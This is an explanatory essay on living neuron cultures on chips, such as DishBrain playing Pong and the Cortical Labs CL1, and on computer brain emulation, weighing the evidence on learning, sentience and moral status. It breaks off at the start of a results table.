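# Could living neurons on a chip be a mind, and how far are computers from simulating a brain?

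## Neural cultures, brain simulations and the meanings of "mind"

A neural culture is a population of living neurons in a dish, usually a flat layer on a chip with electrodes in its surface. A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how a network of model neurons behaves over time. Biologists have long used cultures to study how nerve cells develop and respond to drugs, and neuroscientists use simulations to test ideas about circuits. Both kinds of work have recently become more ambitious. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells a self-contained device, the CL1, in which real neurons exchange electrical signals with a simulated world. The company markets it as a biological computer in which living cells do part of the processing and ordinary electronics handle input and output. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that feasibility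 studies on large clusters of graphics processors have run networks that approach the human brain in size, though with heavily simplified neurons.

A neural culture has living neurons but little of a brain's organisation, while a simulation copies some of that organisation without any living material. Whether either could be a mind depends on whether a mind needs living neurons, a brain's organisation, or both. Ordinary experience doesn't help much in settling this, because humans and other animals have both.

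### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. The cell keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, it jumps and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon. Neurons also spike without any outside stimulus. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some mouse neurons fire less than once in a thousand seconds and others fifty times a second or more. A few nervous systems hardly use spikes. Most neurons of the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* seem to rely on graded changes of voltage instead.

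A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another. At a chemical synapse, an arriving spike releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and make the next cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Activity can strengthen, weaken, add or remove synapses. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and it is the usual explanation of how brains learn. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

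This picture leaves out a good deal of brain signalling. Some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours through gap junctions. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole groups of cells respond, sometimes for hours. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the number of non-neuronal cells in a human brain at 84 billion, about the same as the number of neurons. Most are glia, which support neurons and also affect how they work. A living culture may contain some of these components without anyone having planned it, but a programmer has to add them to a simulation.

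### From skin cells to a chip

The human neurons in these devices are grown in a laboratory, not taken from a brain. Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that technicians take a little blood or skin, turn some of its cells into stem cells, and grow neurons from those. These are induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary body cells that a laboratory has returned to a state from which they can become almost any type of cell. Because stem cells keep dividing, one donation can supply neurons indefinitely.

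The most detailed method for growing the neurons comes from Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, the paper that introduced DishBrain, a culture that played the video game Pong. One of their stem-cell lines came from a newborn's skin cells, reprogrammed with four genes carried in by a virus. The team turned stem cells into neurons in two ways. In the slower one, two drugs block chemical signals that would otherwise steer the cells away from becoming nervous tissue. After twelve days a growth factor directs them towards the type found in the front of the brain, and after about a month they are ready for the chip, with roughly a million on each. Widespread spontaneous firing appears around day 80. The faster method switches on a single gene, NGN2, and produces active neurons, most of them excitatory, in two to three and a half weeks. The choice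 of method matters for any argument about minds, because "human neurons on a chip" can refer to quite different mixtures of cells. The team also used cells from mouse embryos, which need no stem-cell stage.

The cells sit on a multielectrode array, a chip whose electrodes both record from the neurons and stimulate them. The electrodes can detect a spike because it slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell. DishBrain's chip had 26,400 electrodes in an area of about eight square millimetres, and the system read 1,024 of them at a time, sampling each 20,000 times a second. Software filtered out slow drift, estimated the background noise, and registered a spike whenever the signal rose far enough above it. To stimulate the neurons, an electrode delivers a brief pulse, first of one polarity and then of the other, which can make nearby neurons fire.

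DishBrain recorded the cells' activity through 1,024 electrodes but sent them information about the game through only eight. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CL1 has a simpler array of 64 electrodes, of which 60 are usable. The recording electrodes also pick up the chip's own pulses, which can look like neural activity. DishBrain's software therefore had to ignore its readings around each pulse, and an early version did this so badly that the team suspected it had inflated scores in the pilot tests.

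Reading and writing together make a closed loop, in which the neurons' activity changes the stimulation they receive next. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study of cultures on the CL1, write one pass through the loop as

*y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*)))

Here *x* is information about the task, such as the direction of a target. The encoder *e* turns it into a pattern of pulses, the biological network *b* responds with spikes, and the decoder *d* converts the spikes into an action *y*. The action's score determines the feedback, which is a further set of pulses. Zhou and colleagues hold *e* and *d* fixed during each learning phase so that only *b* can change. If the decoder were also learning, a rising score might come from the software rather than the cells. Even with *e* and *d* fixed, *b* drifts because living networks rewire spontaneously, so a convincing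 experiment also needs control cultures that receive no useful feedback.

### Four things people mean by "mind"

The word "mind" covers at least four things, and a score that still rises under good controls is strong evidence for only one of them.

Adaptive behaviour is the least demanding meaning of "mind". A system behaves adaptively when experience changes its responses in a way that suits its circumstances. Researchers can measure this from outside by comparing performance before and after training, but the evidence from neural cultures is still at an early stage. The review *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* describes measurable learning as something that still needs work, whereas Kagan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both report observing it.

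Goal-directed agency means choosing actions because of where they lead, and switching to other means when the usual ones fail. A culture can score well in a game without having any goal of its own. Zhou and colleagues define a favourable outcome as one that is favourable from the designer's perspective, and Kagan and colleagues describe their culture's goal-directed behaviour as "externally defined". The experimenters wanted the ball to hit the paddle, and the score alone cannot show whether the cells were pursuing anything.

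Consciousness is having subjective experience of any kind, even a faint sensation of light with no thought attached. There is no agreed test for it, and the leading theories conflict on whether isolated tissue could be conscious.

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It requires consciousness, but consciousness may not require sentience, since we can at least imagine a creature that sees colours and is indifferent to all of them. Kagan and colleagues used the word in a weaker sense, for a system that is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A system could meet that definition without feeling anything, and their choice of word started a dispute.

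Learning to play a video game would not show that a neural culture has feelings. In the demonstration that Scientific American describes, 200,000 human neurons clumsily steered a character through the 1993 shooting game Doom. Wrong moves brought random, unpredictable signals and right moves brought orderly ones. If such a culture made fewer wrong moves over time, one explanation would be that the noise was unpleasant and the cells learned to avoid it. Kagan and colleagues raise another explanation for Pong, which doesn't involve feelings. Predictable stimulation may stabilise the connections that are active when it arrives, and unpredictable stimulation may disrupt them. Patterns of connection that lead to noise would then tend to break up, while patterns that lead to order would tend to last, and the score would go up. Both explanations predict the same learning, so observing it gives no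 reason to prefer either one.

Kagan rejects the idea that the cells enjoy the game, and asks whether a computer would "like or dislike the reward function" of a learning program. The comparison shows that rewards and penalties can shape behaviour in a machine that few people believe has feelings. It doesn't show that the culture has none, because the culture is made of neurons, the cells every human brain uses to produce pain, and the program is not. Kagan's company also sells the cultures, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere. Some comes from Talavera and Ulmann (2025), who report in *Brain Organoid Computing*, a survey of computing with living neural tissue, other researchers' view that neither learning nor complex activity is by itself a sign of consciousness. That view leaves the question open even for a culture that learns nothing, so a culture's score in the game can't settle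 whether it feels anything.

Sentience matters in this debate because of its link to moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Destroying someone's CL1 wrongs the owner, and if the culture has moral status, it may wrong the culture too. If the culture can suffer, things can go badly for it, which gives people a reason to care how they treat it regardless of its usefulness. Adaptive behaviour alone provides no such reason. A heating controller adapts when it learns what time a household wakes up, but people have no moral obligations to it. Philosophers disagree over whether sentience is the only basis for moral status, and some would also count agency, or consciousness without pleasure or pain. The capacity to suffer is the least controversial of these grounds, so it is the one most likely to determine how cultures are treated.

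### Simulation and emulation

Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably for computer models, but Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail.

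Their example is a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the stored memory, or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not help, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, and a great many different inner systems could have written the same pages.

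The phrase "at some chosen level" allows a model to leave out a lot of detail. Large simulations commonly use point neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold but have no shape or internal chemistry. A network of them might reproduce the causes of behaviour at the level of spikes passing between cells, while leaving out everything that happens inside a cell. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model is for. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for an emulation and treat accuracy separately, so a model could qualify as an emulation but be a poor one. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the brain being modelled.

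They deliberately leave consciousness out of their report, including their definition. A perfect emulation would do what the brain does for the same reasons. Concluding that it would also be a mind requires a further premise, usually functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. On that view, an emulation running on silicon could feel pain if it captured the right causes. Those who think the substrate (the physical material) matters can accept that the emulation is perfect and still deny that it feels pain.

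### How many neurons

Neuron counts give a rough sense of scale, though some are much more reliable than others. The best count is for the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed every neuron in the brain of one adult female from electron microscope images and found 139,255 neurons, with 54.5 million synapses between them.

The evidence for the 86 billion neurons that textbooks and papers usually attribute to the human brain is surprisingly weak. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the number to a 2009 study of four male brains. With so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and gave an interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers age, sex,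 brain weight and laboratory error as reasons for the difference and finds none of them satisfactory.

| System | Neurons | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole body, hermaphrodite | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Brain of one adult female | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| CL1 culture | 200,000 to about 800,000 | The Doom culture; a typical full culture | Scientific American; Schottlender and colleagues |
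| Mouse | 63 to 70 million | Adult brain | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human | 61 to 99 billion | Adult brain; the usual figure is 86 billion | Goriely |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to what a nervous system can do. Even the smaller CL1 culture has more neurons than a fruit fly, yet Kagan calls the Doom culture less complex than an insect.

### What each one lacks

Evolution shaped the wiring of the fly's neurons, which sit in a body with eyes, legs and wings, while a culture's neurons settle on the chip more or less at random. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a single flat layer allows far fewer connections than the three-dimensional brain of even a small animal, that the stimulation is much coarser than the senses of simple organisms, and that their cells had nothing like a sense of bodily position. So we should ask what cultures lack that a brain has, and whether a mind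 requires any of it. If a mind requires a certain structure or a body, adding more neurons might not help.

Simulations leave out many features of the brains they are meant to copy, which makes them less accurate and may also affect whether they could be minds. Most models contain little or no neuromodulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Recordings of activity and maps of wiring from the same animal are extremely rare, so modellers have to guess many of the values that determine how strongly one cell drives another. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Experiments on small animals may settle that, but they would not settle whether such an emulation feels anything.

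## DishBrain: a culture that played Pong and the dispute over its sentience

Researchers had connected neural cultures to simulated worlds before DishBrain. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023), a paper from Cortical Labs, credits earlier groups with showing that cultures adapt to stimulation. It describes the earlier evidence for goal-directed learning as inconclusive, because the effects were not robust, the reports lacked detail, or the work had not gone through full peer review. Kagan and colleagues sought stronger evidence with a game simple enough to convey to the cells through eight electrodes.

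### How the culture controlled the paddle

In this version of Pong, a ball moved at a fixed speed around a court and a single paddle slid up and down one side. The eight stimulating electrodes were in a part of the chip that the team designated as the sensory area. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed. Its distance from the paddle's side determined the pulse rate, which rose from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side.

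Of the 1,024 recording electrodes, 626 lay in the sensory area. The team divided the rest among four motor regions, two for "up" and two for "down", to make it harder for a pulse to push the paddle the right way just by spreading to the nearest region. Every hundredth of a second, software counted the spikes and moved the paddle in the direction with more activity. Few cultures fire evenly across a chip, so the software also rescaled the activity in both directions around a common target. Otherwise, a lopsided culture would quickly drive the paddle to one end of its track.

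Each time the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave the same signal, pulsing together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, random electrodes pulsed at random moments for four seconds. Stimulation then stopped for four seconds before a new ball set off in a random direction. Each session lasted 20 minutes.

The random pulses also had twice the voltage of the predictable signal, enough in theory to force cells to fire whatever state they were in, and they went on forty times as long. If the cultures responded differently to hits and misses, the strength or length of the stimulation could be part of the reason.

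### The free energy principle

The team chose this feedback because of the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors, developed to explain how brains and other living systems behave. A living thing can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to keep encountering the kinds of input that go with those conditions. The theory measures how far an input *s* departs from what the system expects by its surprise,

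surprise = −ln *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of that input under the system's internal model of the world. An input that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 6.9. Calculating surprise directly would mean considering every possible cause of the input, which is usually impractical. Friston's proposal is that living systems reduce a more manageable quantity, the variational free energy:

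*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *D* is the gap between the system's current estimate of what caused the input and the best estimate its model allows. *D* is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise, and a system that keeps *F* low also keeps its surprise low.

There are two ways to do this. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Friston calls the combination of revising expectations and acting "active inference". In this theory, the internal model's "beliefs" are probability distributions, which a system can have without thinking.

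When a DishBrain culture misses the ball, a computer sends it random input, which is impossible to predict. The culture can't get rid of the surprise by revising its expectations, so its only remaining option is to make the random input less frequent by hitting the ball. The theory therefore predicts that a culture will improve without food, dopamine or any other conventional reward.

Kagan and colleagues also looked for signs of surprise in the cells. They divided the electrodes into 18 clusters and calculated the entropy of the firing in each, a measure of how evenly it was mixed between spikes and silence. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. This support is only indirect, because a culture can fire in varied ways without having a model of anything. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive.

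### What happened in the 399 sessions

The main experiment compared mouse and human cultures with three kinds of control.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cultures | Living neurons, with full game input | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Human cultures | Living neurons, with full game input | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Rest | Living neurons, with no stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures |
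| Media only | Electrical noise on a chip without cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Software | Random numbers | 38 | 3 random seeds |

The main score was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. The team compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. Only the mouse and human cultures improved. In the last fifteen minutes, both outscored every control group, and the human cultures did slightly better than the mouse cultures.

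Kagan and colleagues report a *t* statistic for the improvement in rally length of 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. If the test compared the start of each session with the later part of the same session, dividing *t* by the square root of the number of sessions gives an effect size. On that assumption, the mouse cultures improved by about 0.6 standard deviations and the human cultures by about 0.9, which psychologists would usually call a medium and a large effect.

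The p-values are harder to trust. The human result has a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is only possible if the test treated the 138 sessions as independent. They came from eleven cultures, and sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble each other. With eleven independent units, a *t* of 10.44 would give a p-value of around one in a million, which is still very small, but an analysis by culture might also have produced a smaller *t*. The team also didn't randomise the experiments, and the people running them knew which condition each culture was in.

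Extra paddle movement can't explain the improvement, because the software control moved its paddle more than any other group and did no better. Kidney-derived cells, which don't fire, also showed no learning. The living cultures missed fewer opening serves as the session went on and had more rallies of over three hits. In the later period, though, the human cultures reliably beat only the software control on these long rallies, while the mouse cultures beat all three controls.

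### A poor start for the human cultures

In the first five minutes, the human cultures did worse than the mouse cultures, the empty chips and the random software. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells were controlling the paddle badly at first, or perhaps exploring. Exploration doesn't explain the result very well, because a culture that tried out movements at random should do about as well as the random software. Doing worse suggests a systematic problem, such as pulses that tended to push the paddle the wrong way.

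Whatever caused the poor start, some of the human cultures' improvement may have been recovery from it. If the start of stimulation disrupts a culture and the disruption wears off, its score will rise even if it learns nothing. The effect size of 0.9 therefore probably overstates how much the human cultures learned. However, recovery would normally bring them back only to the level of the controls, and they finished above it. The claim that they learned depends much more on that final difference than on how steeply their scores rose. The mouse results are easier to interpret because the authors report no such poor start for the mouse cultures.

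It is also unclear how long any learning lasted. Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement between days, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session. They attribute this to their choice of cortical cells, which they say are not specialised for long-term memory. But if stimulation temporarily changed how the cells fired, scores would also be expected to rise during each session and then reset.

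### Was the feedback responsible?

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a hit or a miss. One group of cultures received the usual feedback. In a "silent" group, all stimulation paused after a miss until the ball restarted, and hits triggered no special signal. A "no-feedback" group received the ball's position throughout, but a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. The team compared each culture's performance with its own performance at rest.

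Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved during the session, so information about the ball was evidently not enough by itself for a culture to improve. The cultures with the usual feedback also finished ahead of the other two groups. The silent group finished ahead of the no-feedback group by a smaller margin.

The experiment can't establish that the cultures improved because the noise followed their own mistakes. The no-feedback group had no link between errors and consequences, but it also lacked the strong random pulses and the restarts that the usual group received. A better control would replay the pulses from one culture's game to a second culture, which would get the same amount of noise but at moments unrelated to its own misses. If that second culture improved just as much, the noise itself would be changing the cells' firing in a way that happened to suit the game. Kagan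 and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed between conditions and propose future tests with stimulation independent of the game.

The silent group also raises a difficulty for the theory. Several seconds of silence is about as predictable as an input can be, so a culture that avoids surprise might be expected to miss the ball in order to get it. The authors reply that after a miss the ball still moves off in a random direction, which makes missing less predictable than hitting. That is reasonable, but if the silent group had played badly, the theory could have explained that too, by the predictability of silence, so the result that did occur gives it little support.

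The entropy measurements don't resolve this. Adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy was higher after silence than after random pulses, even though the cultures learned less from silence. This may be partly mathematical. When firing is sparse, entropy per spike rises as firing falls, so a pause in stimulation could raise it without anything resembling surprise.

### Later analyses, and a gel that plays Pong

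Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, including several of the original DishBrain authors, reanalyzed the DishBrain recordings in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025). They picked 30 representative recording channels and measured how closely activity in each pair rose and fell together. Between the first and last two minutes of play, these correlations strengthened and the network became less divided into separate clusters. Neither change appeared in cultures at rest, but those cultures received no stimulation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of learning from those of 20 minutes of stimulation.

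The same study compared the cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, programs that learn by trial and error. A culture played about 69 rallies per session, so Khajehnejad and colleagues gave each program 70. The cultures reached longer average rallies than all three programs, whether the programs received an image of the court or just a few numbers. Such programs normally train on far more games, however, and 70 rallies gave them little chance to learn. The result supports a claim about how much the cultures improved from limited experience, but it does not show that they play Pong better than a trained program.

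*Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior*, a 2026 study, also uses DishBrain data, from 24 cultures and 437 sessions, to look for activity patterns that distinguish successful from unsuccessful learning. The averages include cultures that didn't improve. Since both studies use recordings from the original system, neither is an independent replication. Later learning tests on the CL1 use different tasks.

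A Pong score can rise without any living cells. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-filled polymer gel to a simulated game of Pong. Electrical stimulation draws ions (charged particles) through the gel towards the active electrodes. The ions move in quickly and drift away slowly, so the gel's present state depends on earlier stimulation. The team used the concentration of ions at different places to control the paddle, and the gel's play improved, by about 10 per cent according to Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice*. Strong told ScienceAlert that the team had shown memory in the gel but not yet learning.

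The gel shows that a lump of material can get better at Pong because its past affects how it behaves now, so an improving score is poor evidence for anything mental. It doesn't prove that DishBrain's neurons were doing something equally simple, because the two systems use different electrodes and signals, and synapses can change in many more ways than a cloud of ions can.

Some neuroscientists found the original result sound and unsurprising. Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects expert comments for journalists, that networks of neurons in the brain learn and adapt in the same way. She described the dishes as showing simple circuit responses. By contrast, the 2025 review *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* counts the Pong experiment among the landmark demonstrations of goal-directed behaviour in cultures.

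### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

The title of the DishBrain paper states that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience", and its conclusion describes their behaviour as "intelligent and sentient". Thirty researchers objected in a letter to *Neuron*, the journal that had published the paper, titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the others signed it after commenting on the text. The signatories described a widespread negative reaction among scientists and defended it as legitimate. They argued that the paper used terms without support, oversold its results and failed to cite relevant earlier work.

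Steven Novella, a neurologist, had made a similar complaint in The NESS (2022), a sceptics' publication. In his view even "playing Pong" is a metaphor, because the cells only receive pulses and fire, and people choose to display this as a ball and a paddle. The same recordings could drive a different picture. This is a fair point about what the culture could know, since nothing in its input identifies the game as a game. But it isn't evidence against learning, because an animal can learn which response to make without understanding the experimenter's purpose.

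The DishBrain team replied in the same journal with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They explained that they had meant their vocabulary to be "deflationary", giving familiar words a modest technical meaning, as work on the free energy principle does with "surprise" and "beliefs". By "sentience" they meant adaptive responsiveness to input. They pointed out that a survey had found at least 71 definitions of "intelligence" and that their usage agreed with many of them. They conceded that the original paper's introduction had left out the earlier studies the critics named, for lack of space, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

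The reply does establish that Kagan and colleagues were not claiming to have found feelings in a dish. Their published paper defines sentience, using a definition from existing literature. But readers can still take a different meaning from the title. The 2021 preprint already had "sentience" in its title, while Kagan and colleagues say they added a clear definition in the peer-reviewed version, after comments from other scientists. The company's publicity didn't play down the work either. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) quotes a Cortical Labs post that describes its creation as "lit with the promethean fire of the human mind".

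The definition is also very broad. A gel whose ions rearrange under stimulation, and whose later responses change as a result, comes close to meeting it. If the gel counts as sentient, calling DishBrain "sentient" adds almost no information beyond calling it "adaptive", though the word suggests much more. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, avoids the term in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because readers can easily confuse its weaker and stronger senses. The appeal to 71 definitions of intelligence has a similar weakness, because with so many to choose from, an adaptive system is likely to satisfy several.

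So Balci and colleagues had good reason to object to the wording. But their objection doesn't undermine the measurements or show that the cultures feel nothing.

### From unpredictable stimulation to suffering

Milford, Shaw and Starke, who work on ethics, gave more weight to the team's theory than to the words it used. They asked what would follow if the free energy principle were the right way to think about both DishBrain and consciousness.

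Their argument starts from the work of Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who has developed a theory of consciousness from the free energy principle, partly with Friston. Solms holds that a creature feels growing uncertainty as "unpleasure" and a return to certainty as pleasure. Each time DishBrain misses the ball, which happens dozens of times in a session, the experimenters train it with a burst of input designed to be as unpredictable as possible. If Solms is right, and if the culture has any experience at all, each burst might feel bad.

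To assess whether DishBrain could suffer, Milford and colleagues use four conditions from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. A system suffers only if it is conscious, has a model of itself that lets it experience a state as its own, feels that state as bad because it frustrates the system's preferences, and can't distance itself from the feeling. They conclude that DishBrain provides no clear evidence of suffering but is compatible with these conditions. They doubt that the present device is conscious, because it has so few neurons compared with a human brain and because Solms and Friston themselves hold that not every predictive process produces consciousness. Milford and colleagues are mainly concerned about larger and more complex successors.

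The argument persuades only those who accept Solms's addition to the free energy principle, and one can accept the principle without it. Kagan and colleagues apply the principle to any self-organising system, at every scale. If rising uncertainty were always unpleasant, bacteria would suffer whenever their surroundings became erratic. Solms and Friston avoid this result by requiring a certain kind of complexity, so the important question is whether a flat, randomly wired culture has it. The free energy principle alone is not enough to settle that. Friston is in a more awkward position than his co-authors because he helped develop both the experiment and the theory of consciousness.

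Random pulses are also probably not the kind of uncertainty Solms has in mind. He is concerned with departures from homeostasis, the balance a body must maintain to stay alive. An animal short of oxygen is in danger, so it makes sense that it would feel bad. The position of a simulated ball does not affect a culture's survival, and an incubator controls the culture's temperature and oxygen. Milford and colleagues treat the feedback as information about the culture's internal state, but it comes from outside, through the same eight electrodes as the ball's position. A defender could reply that neurons also regulate their own firing rates, and that strong pulses may upset this balance. That would make the disturbance more like a bodily one, but would not settle whether anything feels it.

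The team's measurements only partly fit the argument. Entropy did rise after random pulses, but it was higher when the cultures were at rest than at any point in the game, including just after a miss. If high entropy felt bad, leaving a culture alone would be worse for it than making it play. Solms's supporters could answer that a rise in entropy hurts, whatever the starting level. In that case, the silent feedback might have been just as unpleasant as the noise, and removing the random pulses would not make the training humane.

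The weakest part of Milford and colleagues' argument is the case for a self-model. They reason that self-models probably evolved because they help organisms adapt to changing environments, and that DishBrain adapts, so a rudimentary self-model cannot be ruled out. But many things adapt without one. Their argument about detachment is better. Stepping back from an experience takes extra machinery, and there is no reason to think a culture has it, so if DishBrain did have painful experiences, it probably could not detach itself from them.

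In New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, Kagan calls consciousness in these cultures "very unlikely". One of his reasons involves criticality, a state on the boundary between ordered and chaotic activity that some researchers have proposed as a marker of consciousness. His team found that cultures showed it strongly while playing Pong, and concluded that it simply arises when a complex system receives structured input. They may be right that criticality is a poor marker, but its presence in the cultures can't be evidence that the cultures lack consciousness. Rejecting the marker because the cultures show it assumes that they aren't conscious.

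The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime. *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022), published before the Pong paper appeared in *Neuron*, opposed precautionary restrictions on this kind of research because there was no evidence of consciousness and the medical benefits could be large. Milford and colleagues want strict limits, though not a complete moratorium, until there is more agreement about what consciousness is and how to measure it. The limits would cover the number and type of neurons, the uses of the cultures and the length of experiments. Their argument does not show that DishBrain suffered, and several of its steps are weak. But it identifies a feature of the training that could be harmful if a future culture were able to feel anything, which is a more specific reason for care than the fact that the cells are human.

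## The CL1 biological computer: what its cultures have learned

The DishBrain experiments left it unclear whether the feedback had caused the improvement and whether a culture could learn anything besides Pong. Cortical Labs has since turned the laboratory set-up into a product, the CL1, which was first sold in 2025, according to Andrés (2026) in *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena*. Because the units are alike and a central server can control many at once, researchers can now try hundreds of versions of an experiment instead of a few.

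### The device and its cells

The CL1 combines an incubator, a chip with about 60 usable electrodes, and a computer. Cortical Labs says the device handles recording, software and life support itself, and keeps neurons alive for up to six months. TechSpot reports a price of $35,000 in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the CL1 the first commercial platform of its kind, though it also lists an older commercial system, NeuroRighter, for closed-loop work with cultures.

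A pump can replace the fluid that feeds the cells, but people changed it by hand every day for three of the four groups of cultures in Zhou and colleagues' navigation study. The team also let each culture mature on the chip for 60 days before testing it. If a culture's six months start when the cells go onto the chip, about a third of that time has passed before testing begins.

Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. They contrast this with roughly 600 watts for a workstation with a graphics processor. The human brain, by the estimate they cite, runs on 10 to 20 watts. A CL1 uses more than that to support a tiny fraction of the cells, presumably because most of the power goes to the equipment around them.

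News reports give the number of neurons as either 200,000 or 800,000, and both figures are correct, but for different cultures. The 800,000 figure comes from the 2022 Pong culture, as Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* and Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* show, and is also roughly what a CL1 can hold. Recent experiments have used fewer neurons. The Doom culture had about 200,000, and Zhou and colleagues placed 200,000 on each chip in their mixed cultures, half of the type found in the cortex and half of the type found in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They left out the hippocampal half in their later cultures, which therefore had only about 100,000 neurons unless they added more cortical cells to compensate. All of these are starting counts, and some cells will have died by the time of testing.

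### A smell, a grid and three possible moves

The navigation study used a simulated world of 36 squares, in which an agent could move forward or turn left or right. Food on one of the squares gave off an odour that weakened with distance. The agent scored points for reaching the food, which then reappeared elsewhere, and lost points for bumping into a wall.

Software reduced the odour to a single number, *x*, which was −1 if the smell was strongest to the agent's left, 0 if it was strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it was strongest to the right or behind. The encoder turned that number into a pulse rate:

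*F*(*x*) = *F*min + (*F*max − *F*min) × (*x* + 1) / 2

The input electrodes all pulsed together, at a rate that represented a direction. When the rate could range from 4 to 60 pulses a second, 4 meant "left", 32 meant "ahead", and 60 meant "right or behind". In the second half of the study, the input electrodes sat in the middle of the chip, with three output regions around them at equal distances, one for each action. Software counted the spikes in each region, adjusted the counts for each region's earlier activity, and carried out the action whose region had responded most.

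This layout makes the culture's task clearer than in DishBrain, where different electrodes signalled different ball positions. Here the same electrodes deliver pulses whatever the smell, and only the rate changes. To steer well, the culture has to respond to different rates by firing in different places. The encoder and decoder stayed fixed throughout each trial.

After a move that earned a positive reward, the culture received five short, regular bursts of pulses. After any other move, it received random pulses. Both kinds of feedback used the same current and pulse length, and both lasted twice as long as the move. This removes one weakness of the Pong experiment, in which the random pulses were stronger and lasted much longer. But the regular bursts still add up to less than half a second of stimulation, while the random pulses continue for the whole feedback period.

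### Twelve settings out of 1,296

Nobody knows in advance which pulses will get a useful response from a culture, so Zhou and colleagues varied six features of the stimulation, including the slowest and fastest pulse rates, the current, and the length of each pulse. This gave 1,296 combinations. They tried all of them on 16 cultures in short games of 30 moves, then tested the 64 most promising on ten other cultures. Five of those cultures played a single game of 150 moves, and the other five played five games of 30 moves with two-minute rests in between. After about 4,000 hours of play across the whole study, 12 combinations consistently beat the baselines.

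With the best settings, the cultures scored 3.6 times as much as the "culture baseline" in the single long game and 5.6 times as much in the five short ones. The baseline was a recording of spontaneous neural activity that the team replayed through the decoder. The cultures also beat a deep Q-network, a program that uses a small artificial neural network to estimate the reward each action will bring, but by much less. They scored 1.18 times as much as the network in the long game and 1.25 times as much in the short ones.

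The team looked for learning directly by measuring how often the culture's action was the correct one for the smell. Random actions would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

| Trials | Agreement in game 1 | Agreement in game 5 | Average change per game |
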